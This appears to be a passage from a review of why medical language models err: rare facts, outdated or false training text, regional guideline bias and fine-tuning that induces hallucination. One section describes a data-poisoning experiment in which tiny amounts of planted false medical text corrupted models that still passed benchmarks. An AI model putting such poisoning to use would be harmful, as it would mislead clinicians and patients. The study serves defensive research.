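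*MIMIC-RD* (2026) tested models on rare diseases found in real hospital notes, with a similar result. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), the openly available models missed about 60% of the diseases, even when the prompt listed the relevant findings.

### Rare in patients and rare in text

The theorem concerns how often a fact appears in text. A rare disease can appear often because doctors publish reports of unusual patients and teach from them. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that 9 of 10 models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones when the cases came from a radiology teaching collection. Rare diseases made up 45.6% of that collection, compared with 8.6% of a set from clinical practice. Greater exposure to rare diseases in training text is one possible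 reason for the higher scores, but teaching cases may also be unusually clear examples.

Two larger studies found no link between accuracy and prevalence, the share of people who have a disease. *RareArena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 50,000 cases of 4,597 rare diseases from published case reports. Before confirmatory tests, the best model, GPT-4o, named the right disease first in 33.1% of cases. Jiang and colleagues report that *RareArena* found no decline in accuracy as prevalence fell, and attributed differences in accuracy to how often the medical database PubMed mentions each disease. The theorem would lead one to expect accuracy to depend on such mentions. Jiang and colleagues object that these cases come from the same literature on which developers train models, so the number of available cases is a poor measure of how rare a disease is among patients.

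Jiang and colleagues also tried to separate the two explanations. They had no access to the training data, so they compared diseases with equal numbers of cases in their own collection. About 95% of the gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases remained. The number of cases in one collection is a rough proxy for the amount of training text about each disease, and they do not claim to have ruled out exposure as an explanation.

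*A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (Groza, Marcello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, knew the typical features and causal genes of 10,892 rare diseases. For a typical disease, fewer than 10% of all the features listed by either the model or expert databases appeared in both. The quality of the models' lists had no meaningful correlation with the prevalence of the disease, and Groza and colleagues conclude that models do not merely mirror how often something appears on the web. Their analysis does not establish this, because it measured how common the diseases are among people and did not count mentions in text.

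Another result from Groza and colleagues fits the theorem better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recalled a median of 64% of the known causal genes and GPT-4o 61%, far better than either did on features. They note that papers write a gene's name the same way each time but describe a symptom in many different ways. A fact may therefore be harder to learn when its wording varies, even if many papers mention it. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) found a similar contrast when it tested models on single medical facts, with accuracy of 93% for clinical drugs and 41% for signs and symptoms. The paper attributes the low accuracy in some categories mainly to rare entities, but varied wording could also contribute.

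A model can score low on a rare disease without lacking knowledge of it. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) tested four models from China on 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease that inflames cartilage. DeepSeek-V3 correctly diagnosed 32% of the rare disease cases from the history alone and 71% after it received examination and test results. Doubao 1.5 went from 36% to 79%. Accuracy on the lung disease was between 82% and 93% throughout.

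These models had evidently learned something about the rare disease, because they could not have got its name from the test results alone. Some of the early errors may have been reasonable, since a doctor with only a history would also consider common diseases first. But Wang and colleagues also found that a model sometimes recognised clues to the rare disease and still chose a more common one as its final diagnosis. The study included only one disease of each kind, so it cannot separate the effect of rarity from the difficulty of diagnosing a disease that affects several organs.

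### Rare facts about common drugs

Some facts about a well-known drug can also be rare in the training data. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers should count individual facts, because mentions of a drug's name can refer to either its uses or its dangers. A model may have been trained on thousands of documents about what the drug treats and very few about who must avoid it. The paper cites an earlier review of Wikipedia's articles on five statins, which are widely used cholesterol-lowering drugs. The reviewers found no incorrect statements, but the articles often left out contraindications and interactions. A model trained on such articles would have gaps where a mistake could harm someone.

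*Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* summarises a scoping review which found that models handled common interactions well but failed on rare ones.

*Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) shows how models fill such gaps. It asked models for the ingredients of 220 traditional Chinese medicines. Licorice is in 55 of them, but the answers listed it for 153 and often omitted uncommon herbs. All the models, including those specialised in Chinese medicine, overused familiar herbs. An ingredient list padded with common herbs looks plausible, much as "penicillin" does in a list of allergies.

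### Checking whether a fact is rare

An investigator should start by writing down the exact fact the model got wrong, such as "drug A is unsafe with drug B", and then estimate how often that fact appears in the training data. The frequency of "drug A" alone may mislead. The prevalence of a condition is also a poor substitute for a count of how often the fact appears, as the radiology teaching cases show.

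The most direct check is to search the training text. *When helpfulness backfires* (2025) used the search tool Infini-gram to count drug names in four large open collections (Dolma, C4, RedPajama and The Pile) and ranked the drugs by frequency. A similar count in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* found that the most frequent medical terms in The Pile were related to depression, stroke and blood pressure, and that names of specific medicines were among the rarest.

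Both studies counted terms. To estimate how often a fact such as a drug interaction appears, an investigator has to search for passages that mention both drugs, including by brand name or synonym, and read a sample to see whether they state the interaction. Developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their training text, so for those models a count in an open collection or in PubMed is only an approximation. It can show that a fact is probably rare, but not that it appears exactly once in the training text.

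To help judge whether a model got a fact wrong because it was rare in the training data, an investigator can ask the same question about several well-documented drugs and several obscure ones, changing only the drug's name. If the model answers correctly only for the well-documented drugs, rarity becomes a more likely cause. If it fails on both groups, the wording of the question or the type of task is a more likely cause.

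The investigator can then add a reliable document containing the fact to the prompt and ask again. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses* (2025) tested retrieval on Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest of its models, and found that it significantly improved accuracy on rare diseases, which would be expected if the model lacked the knowledge. According to LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection*, DeepRare, a system that gives language models search and other tools, was right on its first attempt in 64.4% of 163 difficult rare-disease cases, while five experienced physicians averaged 54.6%. A correct answer after adding the document doesn't prove that the model lacked the fact, because the document may have helped it use something it had already learned.

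Rarity also makes it harder to confirm that a statement is false. Groza and colleagues reviewed 130 disease features that commercial models had proposed. These features seemed likely to be invented because the reference database listed nothing for the affected part of the body. Published reports supported 42.3% of them, a second database listed another 27.0%, and the remaining 30.7% were invalid. For a rare disease, an investigator should search the case reports before treating a missing database entry as evidence of a hallucination.

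## False, outdated and contradictory statements in the training data

A model can also give a wrong answer because it learned a false statement from its training text. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word whether or not the sentence is true, so the model becomes likely to repeat a false claim that appears in many documents.

### How a false statement becomes a stable answer

Suppose a new guideline cuts a drug's starting dose from 10 mg to 5 mg, but 80% of the training sentences about the dose predate the change. A model that reproduces these proportions gives "10 mg" a probability of about 80% and "5 mg" about 20%. If the software always picks the most likely token, it will answer "10 mg" every time. If it picks with some randomness, most answers will still give the old dose, and nearly all the rest will give the new one.

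Missing information causes different errors from outdated information. A model trained on text that gives neither the old dose nor the new one spreads its probability over many plausible doses, so its wrong answers vary and usually match no document. Adding more text of the same kind could fill this gap, but it would only reinforce an outdated dose. The two problems often occur together, because a newly revised recommendation is rare in the training text while the old one is still common.

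### An experiment with planted misinformation

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, directly tested the effect of false training data. Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University replaced a small part of The Pile, an open training dataset, with false medical text. They then compared models trained on the altered versions with models trained on the original.

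According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of the documents in The Pile mentioned these topics. In the first tests, the researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields with false text written by GPT-3.5. The resulting models produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content about other medical topics.

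The researchers then reduced the amount of false text. For vaccines, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, increased harmful content by 4.8% (quoted in Tangermann, *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*). Carew's summary of the study for physicians gives a P value of 0.038. If the false text had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time, so the evidence at this level is not especially strong.

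The figure of 0.001% is a share of all the training text, most of which has nothing to do with vaccines. The share of text on a particular topic is a better guide to the effect on answers about that topic. The 60 topics together took up 4.5% of documents, or an average of about 0.075% each. If those documents were of ordinary length, false text equal to 0.001% of the whole collection would make up about 1.3% of the text on an average topic.

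The corrupted models scored about as well as the uncorrupted ones on five standard medical benchmarks. An error can't lower a benchmark score unless at least one question depends on it, and the same is true of HealthBench's rubrics. TechSpot reports that neither changing the prompt nor further training on instructions repaired the models.

A better method was to check answers against a knowledge graph, a database of verified relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. Software picked out the medical phrases in each answer and looked for matching relationships in the graph. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and its F1 score of 85.7% implies that about one in five flags was a false alarm. The check can show that a statement lacks support, but not whether training text caused the model to make that statement.

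### Bixonimania and the route a falsehood takes

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tried something similar on public chatbots. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Osmanovic Thunström's team invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly gives computer users sore eyes and pink eyelids. In early 2024 the team posted two blog entries and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed). The preprints contained obvious clues that they were fake, including funding from the "Galactic Triad" and, in at least one, a statement that the whole paper was made up.

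In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described the fake disease bixonimania as real and fairly rare, Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Some users had asked about the disease by name, while others had only described discoloured eyelids. *Nature* reported the case in April 2026. People had believed the preprints too. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited them in a paper that the journal *Cureus* later retracted.

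The hoax could have reached the chatbots through training or live web search. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show students how training data shapes a model's output, but the dates suggest that the earliest answers came from search. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, only weeks after the hoax appeared, and developers usually need months to collect text, train a model and release it. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) lists a 2023 knowledge cutoff for all eight models tested, including GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. A model with that cutoff could not have learned from its training text about a disease invented in 2024.

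Copilot searches the web, so it probably found the posts and repeated them. In that case, the false text was in the prompt. When a user supplied the name, a chatbot may also have made up a description. Later models could have learned about bixonimania in training. An investigator could test this by turning search off and comparing models with training cutoffs before and after early 2024. The results would be harder to interpret now because a Wikipedia page and news coverage describe the hoax.

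### Superseded recommendations

Most outdated statements in training text were correct when written. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from thyroid cancer. For invasive tumours that surgeons cannot remove, US guidelines used to include routine whole-body imaging with radioactive iodine. The latest version prioritises starting radiotherapy or drug treatment immediately. A model trained on years of authoritative text supporting the scan could still recommend it first, which could delay treatment.

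*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose the old or the new recommendation, using 721 multiple-choice questions about differences between successive versions of guidelines. Each question offered the current recommendation, the superseded one, two other plausible but wrong options, and "I don't know". The fourth column of the table shows the average of the two other wrong options. The table omits invalid answers, which made up about 9% for the GPT models.

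| Model | Current | Superseded | Each other wrong option | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 0.8% | 36.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 3.2% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 7.0% | 5.6% |

GPT-5 chose the superseded recommendation about ten times as often as either of the other wrong options. Random guessing would have spread the errors evenly. But a superseded recommendation may also look more plausible than an invented option, so the ratio probably overstates how much the models had learned from old text.

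Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' knowledge cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines appear more often in the training text because authors have had more time to cite and discuss them. A model may therefore favour the old recommendation even if its training text includes the new one.

*Facts Fade Fast* provides some evidence for this explanation. It searched Dolma, the open training data for the model OLMo 2, for the titles of Cochrane reviews, which summarise the research on a medical question, and found that titles of older reviews appeared more often. The paper also tested models on 512 questions for which an updated review had reached a different verdict. For example, a 2011 review of long-term antibiotics for preventing urinary infections in children concluded that better studies were needed, and its 2019 update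 found a possible small benefit.

The eight models in that test gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of cases. There were only three possible verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information), so a model guessing at random would give the outdated one about a third of the time. This makes the result weaker evidence than it appears. OLMo 2, whose training text the researchers had searched, gave the outdated verdict least often, in 32.0% of cases. The paper shows that older reviews are more prominent in the training text, but not that this prominence caused particular wrong answers.

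Late 2026 models still have trouble with recent changes in medical advice. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, tested seven of Google's Gemini models, up to Gemini 3.8 Flash. They wrote 630 patient scenarios about advice that the US edition of the reference work BMJ Best Practice had revised between December 2025 and September 2026. On average, 70.9% of the answers followed the revised advice. Web search added 4.6 percentage points, and putting the revised text in the prompt added 15.0. Every model scored lower when given the old edition than it did unaided.

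All but one of the authors worked at Google. A Gemini model graded the answers, although in a separate check it gave the same grade as physicians 89% of the time. Some of the tested models probably finished training before the revised text existed, so they could have learned only the old advice.

*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 a few days after the World Health Organization released its 2024 guideline on chronic hepatitis B, so the model could not have learned the new guideline in training. The test used five cases for which the 2015 and 2024 guidelines recommended different treatment. Seven physicians rated the answers, and agreement with the new guideline was 51% when GPT-4 answered from memory and 91% when it had access to the text. Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

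Tests can also go out of date. Huang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on current cancer guidelines. Its accuracy on the most common type of lung cancer rose from 44.8% to 58.4% on a test with up-to-date answers. Its score fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on MedGUIDE, an older test whose lung cancer answers are now largely obsolete. An investigator should therefore check the date of the reference answer before labelling a model's answer false.

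### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper because its findings are unreliable, copies and citations of the paper remain online. A model's training data may therefore contain the findings in many documents and the retraction notice in only a few.

*AI misuse of retracted literature* tested whether chatbots rely on retracted papers, using questions based on 93 such papers about stem cells. ChatGPT-4o drew on retracted papers in 74 of its answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. DeepSeek's count may be low because it failed to identify the papers, rather than because it recognised the retractions. ChatGPT-4o was the best at identifying the specific paper behind a question.

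In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, none of nine free AI tools handled retracted papers reliably. ChatGPT 5 did best, handling 8 of 15 papers correctly. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, which their makers sell for scientific work, did not produce a fully correct set of answers for any paper. Such tools often search the literature before answering, so these failures may come from retrieval as well as training.

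### Guidelines that disagree between countries

Two guidelines can conflict without either being wrong. For a suspected stroke, US protocols favour a rapid CT scan to rule out bleeding, whereas French protocols favour an early MRI. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives another example, from osteoporosis. US guidelines combine bone density with a fracture risk tool that uses about ten variables, while those of German-speaking countries use a tool with more than fifty.

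For *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases in which US advice on brain and spine imaging conflicted with advice from France, Britain, Canada or a European body. They tested OpenAI's o3 (US), Mistral Large (France) and DeepSeek R1 (China) on these cases. When the prompt named no guideline, each model followed the US advice in 27 of the 30 cases. When the researchers asked in French, the models still followed it in 24 to 26.

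The researchers then told the models which guideline to apply. The table shows how many of 30 answers followed it correctly.

| Guideline named in the prompt | o3 | Mistral Large | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 23 | 24 | 26 |
| Non-US | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Non-US, with web search | 24 | 19 | 15 |
| Non-US, with the full text supplied | 27 | 24 | 26 |

A model makes a factual error if it presents US advice as the content of a French guideline, but not if it follows US advice when the user has not mentioned a country. Bazerbachi and colleagues think the main cause of models' preference for US advice is almost certainly the dominance of US sources in medical text, which would explain why French and Chinese models also have this preference. They could not inspect the training data, and they note that human raters in post-training may have reinforced the preference.

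Other studies found a similar imbalance. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared 731 pairs of cases that differed in whether US or international guidance applied, and the Gemini models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the US versions. Some answers to the international cases included British details, such as calling 999 for an ambulance, but applied criteria more typical of the US. *GP or ChatGPT?*, a study of antibiotic prescribing, found that models were reliable when judged against US guidelines but often failed to cite other countries' national guidelines accurately.

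*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that GPT-5 named the right guideline more often than DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models for most regions, but the Chinese models did better on guidelines from mainland China. A developer's choice of training text may therefore affect which regions' guidelines a model identifies best. No model in the comparison named the right guideline more than 60% of the time for any country or organisation.

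### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

The New York University experiment shows that false training text can cause false answers, but one model wrote all the misinformation, and the researchers concentrated it on chosen topics. False claims on the open web are more varied, and other pages often contradict them. The lowest dose increased harmful content modestly, and Carew notes that the study used only one training collection. The experiment cannot show what share of a chatbot's everyday errors comes from bad text.

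Outdated guidance was the official position for years, and textbooks, reviews and hospital websites repeated it. Text that contradicts it appears later and is scarce at first. Experiments with planted misinformation may therefore understate the problem, because the planted text made up a small share of the text on its topic, whereas outdated text can outnumber the correct version.

The guideline tests involve realistic errors, but none involved removing the old text and retraining the model to see whether the errors disappeared. Together with the experiment, they make it likely that outdated and US-centred text causes many stable errors on questions where guidance has changed or differs by country, but they do not show how common such errors are across all clinical use.

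### Signs and checks when the training data is secret

An investigator can repeat the question that produced the wrong answer in several new conversations, with web search off and no patient record in the prompt. This rules out retrieved documents and false details in the record as explanations. The investigator can then look for the wrong answer in older or foreign guidelines and in retracted papers.

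| Pattern in the answers | More likely cause |
|---|---|
| The same wrong answer each time, matching an old, foreign or retracted source | False or outdated training text |
| Answers that alternate between two recommendations, each with a real source | Contradictory training text |
| Several different wrong answers, with no source for any of them | A gap in the training text |

These patterns are only indications, because a model can also repeat an error consistently if its fine-tuning examples contained it. If the developer has released the pretrained version, asking that version the same question can help show whether the error came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

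If a source first published the false statement after the model's knowledge cutoff, the model did not learn it from that source in training. When an answer seems outdated, an investigator can ask the model what the guideline recommended in each of a series of years, as Guan and colleagues did for 2000 to 2026. A model that endorses the old recommendation for every year has probably learned only that one. But clear patterns are rare. GPT-5's answers were inconsistent in 78% of these tests and changed at the right year in only 3.6%.

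Adding the current guideline to the prompt is a stronger test. If the error disappears, the model probably lacked the new recommendation or gave it too little weight. An error that remains is harder to interpret. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models both the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for 1,709 revisions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change in 98.0% of its answers but included all of it in only 77.9%.

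Most of these incomplete answers probably did not come from outdated training text. Zeng and colleagues examined one small model, Qwen3-4B, in detail and found that it kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. More often, it left out a condition or misstated how strong the recommendation was. Even that outdated content could have come from the prompt, which included the old recommendation. An investigator should supply only the new text, then check whether any remaining error matches the old guideline or is a misreading of the new one.

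Investigators can search open text collections such as Dolma to estimate whether a model's undisclosed training data contains more outdated advice than current advice. They compare the counts for distinctive wording from the old and new recommendations, leaving out passages that quote the old advice to correct it. If the old wording is far more common in the open collection, it is probably also more common in the undisclosed data, since developers draw on much of the same public web.

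## Errors introduced by fine-tuning on clinical notes and medical questions

Fine-tuning can teach a model to hallucinate even when every training example is true. A clinical fine-tuning set usually pairs an input, such as the notes from a hospital stay, with a text written by a doctor, such as the discharge summary. Training makes the model more likely to produce the doctor's text from the notes. But the doctor knew things that weren't in the notes, such as what the patient said that morning. The model can't copy those facts from its input, so it learns how often such statements appear and what they usually contain.

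Suppose 40 of 100 training summaries include advice to finish a course of antibiotics at home, but only 10 of the paired notes mention the course. Of the 90 summaries whose notes don't mention it, 30, or one in three, still include the advice. A model that has learned this proportion will sometimes add the advice when a new patient's notes don't mention antibiotics, including for patients who have none to finish.

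### Discharge summaries with unsupported statements

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, used records from a Boston hospital to test whether removing such statements from the training data helps. Each input was the "brief hospital course", a section that describes the stay for other clinicians, and the target was the discharge instructions a doctor had written for the patient.

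Two medical students in their final years of training checked 100 of the doctors' summaries against the hospital course and found 286 unsupported statements, or 2.86 per summary. Only 15 contradicted the hospital course. The others added something to it, such as a medical condition (52) or a time (35). Most were probably not mistakes by the doctors, who could draw on the rest of the record and on changes made just before discharge. They would be hallucinations only if written by a model that had been given nothing but the hospital course.

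The researchers cleaned a copy of the 100 summaries by deleting or replacing the unsupported statements. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, on either the original or the cleaned set. They put five original examples, five cleaned examples or none in GPT-4's prompt, without fine-tuning it. Each set-up then summarised the same 20 new cases. The table gives averages per summary.

| Set-up | Hallucinations | Missing key facts | Medical jargon |
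|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 100 original examples | 2.60 | 3.77 | 1.05 |
| Llama 2 70B, 100 cleaned examples | 1.55 | 3.73 | 1.68 |
| GPT-4, five original examples | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4, five cleaned examples | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Cleaning the fine-tuning data reduced Llama's hallucinations by 40%. The summaries left out no more key facts than before, though they used somewhat more jargon. The changes in error types fit the proposed mechanism. Across the 20 summaries, unsupported conditions fell from 16 to 7, whereas contradictions, which were rare in the doctors' texts, went from 3 to 4.

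In one of the paper's made-up cases, a woman takes metformin for diabetes. The model trained on the original summaries wrote that she should increase her dose to 1,000 mg twice a day, which nothing in the hospital course supported. The model trained on the cleaned summaries wrote that she should continue her medications as before. Both models wrongly added an instruction to keep taking antibiotics at home, so cleaning the training summaries did not prevent every unsupported addition.

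The test was small, and the number of hallucinations varied widely between summaries, with a standard deviation of about two, so a difference of 1.05 between two sets of 20 could be due to chance. GPT-4 made 14 hallucinations in one set and 8 in the other, a difference that Hegselmann and colleagues call marginal. It made only 9 with no examples in its prompt, which suggests that it picked up some of the doctors' habit from just five example summaries. The labels are also uncertain, because the two students had independently agreed on only a little over half of the statements on the final lists.

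Common automatic scores can hide the problem because they measure how closely a summary's wording matches the doctor's. An older type of model, trained on about 80,000 of the original pairs, came first on most of these scores. But when the students rated summaries for quality, they placed a version trained on about 21,000 pairs level with or below Llama, and well below GPT-4. A developer who chooses a model by its automatic scores may therefore choose the one that has best learned to add unsupported facts.

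### Radiology reports that mention missing scans

Radiologists usually compare a new X-ray with the patient's earlier ones and write that a finding is "unchanged" or "worse". In a large public collection of chest X-ray reports, 76.3% contain at least one word of this kind, according to *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022). The share that actually make comparisons is somewhat lower, because a phrase such as "degenerative changes" describes a finding rather than a change since an earlier scan. A model trained on these reports but given only the current image cannot determine whether anything has changed, yet one system described the outline of the heart as "stable".

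Ramesh and colleagues trained a small language model to delete comparisons with earlier scans from radiology reports, which cut the number of comparison words by 68%. They then retrained a report generator on the edited reports. Its output became slightly closer in meaning to reference reports edited by a radiologist and two medical students. The paper describes far fewer references to earlier scans in the output but does not count them.

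This generator selects whole reports or sentences from the collection instead of composing new ones. When it outputs a false "unchanged", it is repeating a comparison that a radiologist made about a different patient, and it cannot repeat a comparison that has been deleted from the collection. The result therefore shows little about what a model that composes its own text would learn. Deletion also loses information, since "Heart size is stable" needs a replacement that gives the actual size. The deletion tool also left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours."

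*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) provides more direct evidence. Experts judged a model's reports on 33 imaging studies. Before fine-tuning, 33% of the reports mentioned an earlier examination. After ordinary fine-tuning, 45% did, an increase of only four reports. Preference training, which shows a model pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more likely, then reduced the share to between 18% and 24%. However, one of the three preference settings raised the share of reports with a major error from 61% to 85%.

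*Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (2026) adjusts the model's internal states during generation, without changing the training data. It measures success partly by the share of tokens in phrases such as "compared to" and "again seen". A model could score perfectly on this measure by never comparing anything, so the paper also measures clinical accuracy.

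Another approach is to supply the earlier scans. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) points out that the comparisons are appropriate in the original reports and become hallucinations only when the model lacks the earlier study. With that study in the input, a model can learn to make real comparisons instead of inventing them. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) describes systems that receive earlier images, earlier reports or both. However, old findings from this added material can end up in the new report. *SURE-Med* (2025) tries to prevent this by keeping only entries from earlier studies that match the current image.

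Recent models can compare a patient's X-rays, but not always reliably. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a company's account of its own product, includes a patient whose chest X-ray had worsened by the second day of antibiotics. Given this X-ray and the earlier one, the company's system and GPT-5.4 described the change correctly. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrongly reported an enlarged heart, and Claude Opus 4.7 missed a large collection of fluid and reported catheters that were not there. A single case from a vendor's report is not enough to rank the models.

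### Training on facts the model did not know

In the summaries and X-ray reports, the fact was missing from the input. Fine-tuning on medical questions can create a different gap, because a question such as "Which gene causes this syndrome?" comes with no record, and the model may never have learned the answer in pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of training a model on answers it had not already learned. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, and short general-knowledge questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

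The researchers first tested what the model already knew by asking each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. A fact was highly known if the most likely answer was always right, and maybe known if it was only sometimes right. It was weakly known if only sampled answers were ever right, and unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. By this test, 36% of the facts in the question collection were unknown.

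The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures and tested them on questions outside the training set. They measured accuracy at an early stop after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on separate questions peaked, and again after 50 passes, when the model had learned every training answer. The table shows accuracy on test facts that the model could reliably recall before fine-tuning.

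| Facts in the fine-tuning set | Early stop | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture of all four | 98.0% | 95.5% |

After 50 passes through unknown facts alone, the model's accuracy on well-known facts fell to 55.8%. The unknown facts did little harm when training stopped early, because the model learned them much more slowly than known ones and had absorbed few of them by then. Training on the natural mixture lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. A training set made up entirely of unknown facts is extreme, and a typical one would do much less damage.

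A simple formula describes the trend across the mixtures:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the share of the whole training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and *u* is the same share for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half would lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy for this mixture also fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% at the end of training.

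The harm spread to kinds of question that were absent from the training set. Learning previously unknown answers about where places are, for instance, could make the model worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model learns a general behaviour of producing an answer whether or not its existing knowledge supports it. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites later work suggesting another cause, which is that the words of a newly learned answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts and can displace a correct answer.

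Replacing the unknown answers in the training set with "I don't know" prevented most of this damage. With early stopping, the model trained on the half-unknown mixture answered every question and got 57% wrong. With the replacements, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, so about 22% of all questions got a wrong answer. Correct answers also fell, from 43% of all questions to about 36%. This tradeoff may be worthwhile in medicine, where a clinician can look up the answer when the model responds "I don't know".

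Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on one-line answers to non-medical questions. The closest clinical parallel would be a model trained for many passes on questions about rare diseases or obscure drug interactions. Developers can reduce the risk of hallucination by stopping training early or by removing examples that contain facts the model does not know. The researchers report that Meta applied the same idea to Llama 3 by matching its instruction examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

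### Whether medical specialisation helps

Four medical models generally hallucinated more than seven general-purpose ones on tests of medical reasoning and recall, as would be expected if fine-tuning can increase hallucination. The median share of responses free of hallucination was 51.3% for the medical models and 76.6% for the general ones. The reported statistics imply that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of a general model with a medical one.

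But the two groups differed in much more than specialisation. The medical group included PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca and AlpaCare, small models built on early versions of Meta's Llama. The general group included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model from 2025. The medical models could have come last even if fine-tuning had improved all of them. To measure the effect of specialisation, the comparison needed to include the models that the medical ones were built on.

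Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, found that medical models hallucinated slightly less often than general models. They gave 131 difficult health prompts to 15 models and used a set of AI agents to detect hallucinations. The two medical models, MedGemma-27B and HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, hallucinated on 64% of the prompts on average, and the general models on 67%. This three-point gap is too small to mean much, because with 131 prompts each model's rate has a margin of error of about eight points in either direction, even before accounting for errors by the detector, which was right about 82% of the time.

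The researchers kept only prompts on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had hallucinated, so the hallucination rates are much higher than ordinary use would produce. This selection may also have put later OpenAI models at a disadvantage if they share weaknesses with those two, which would make the general group look worse.

MedGemma hallucinated significantly less than Gemma 3, the Google model on which it is based, in every category of error. Because the models share a base, their age and general design cannot explain the difference. Specialisation can therefore reduce hallucination, at least in this model and on the prompts tested.

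Size probably matters less than the base model, although the evidence is thin. Pan and colleagues found no correlation between size and hallucination. For example, MedGemma-27B hallucinated less (65.1%) than the general models Qwen3-32B (77.4%) and QwQ-32B (80.2%). These three models are similar in size, though, so the example mainly shows that models of the same size can differ widely. The most plausible explanation for the conflict between the two comparisons is that the first compared medical models built on old, weak bases with recent leading models, while the medical models in the second had much stronger bases.

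The comparison of MedGemma with its base model, Gemma 3, in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* measures exam accuracy, not hallucination. The smallest MedGemma scored 64.1% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, against 52.4% for the Gemma 3 model of the same size. But specialisation reduced the model's accuracy on college biology, a neighbouring subject, from 77.8% to 70.8%.

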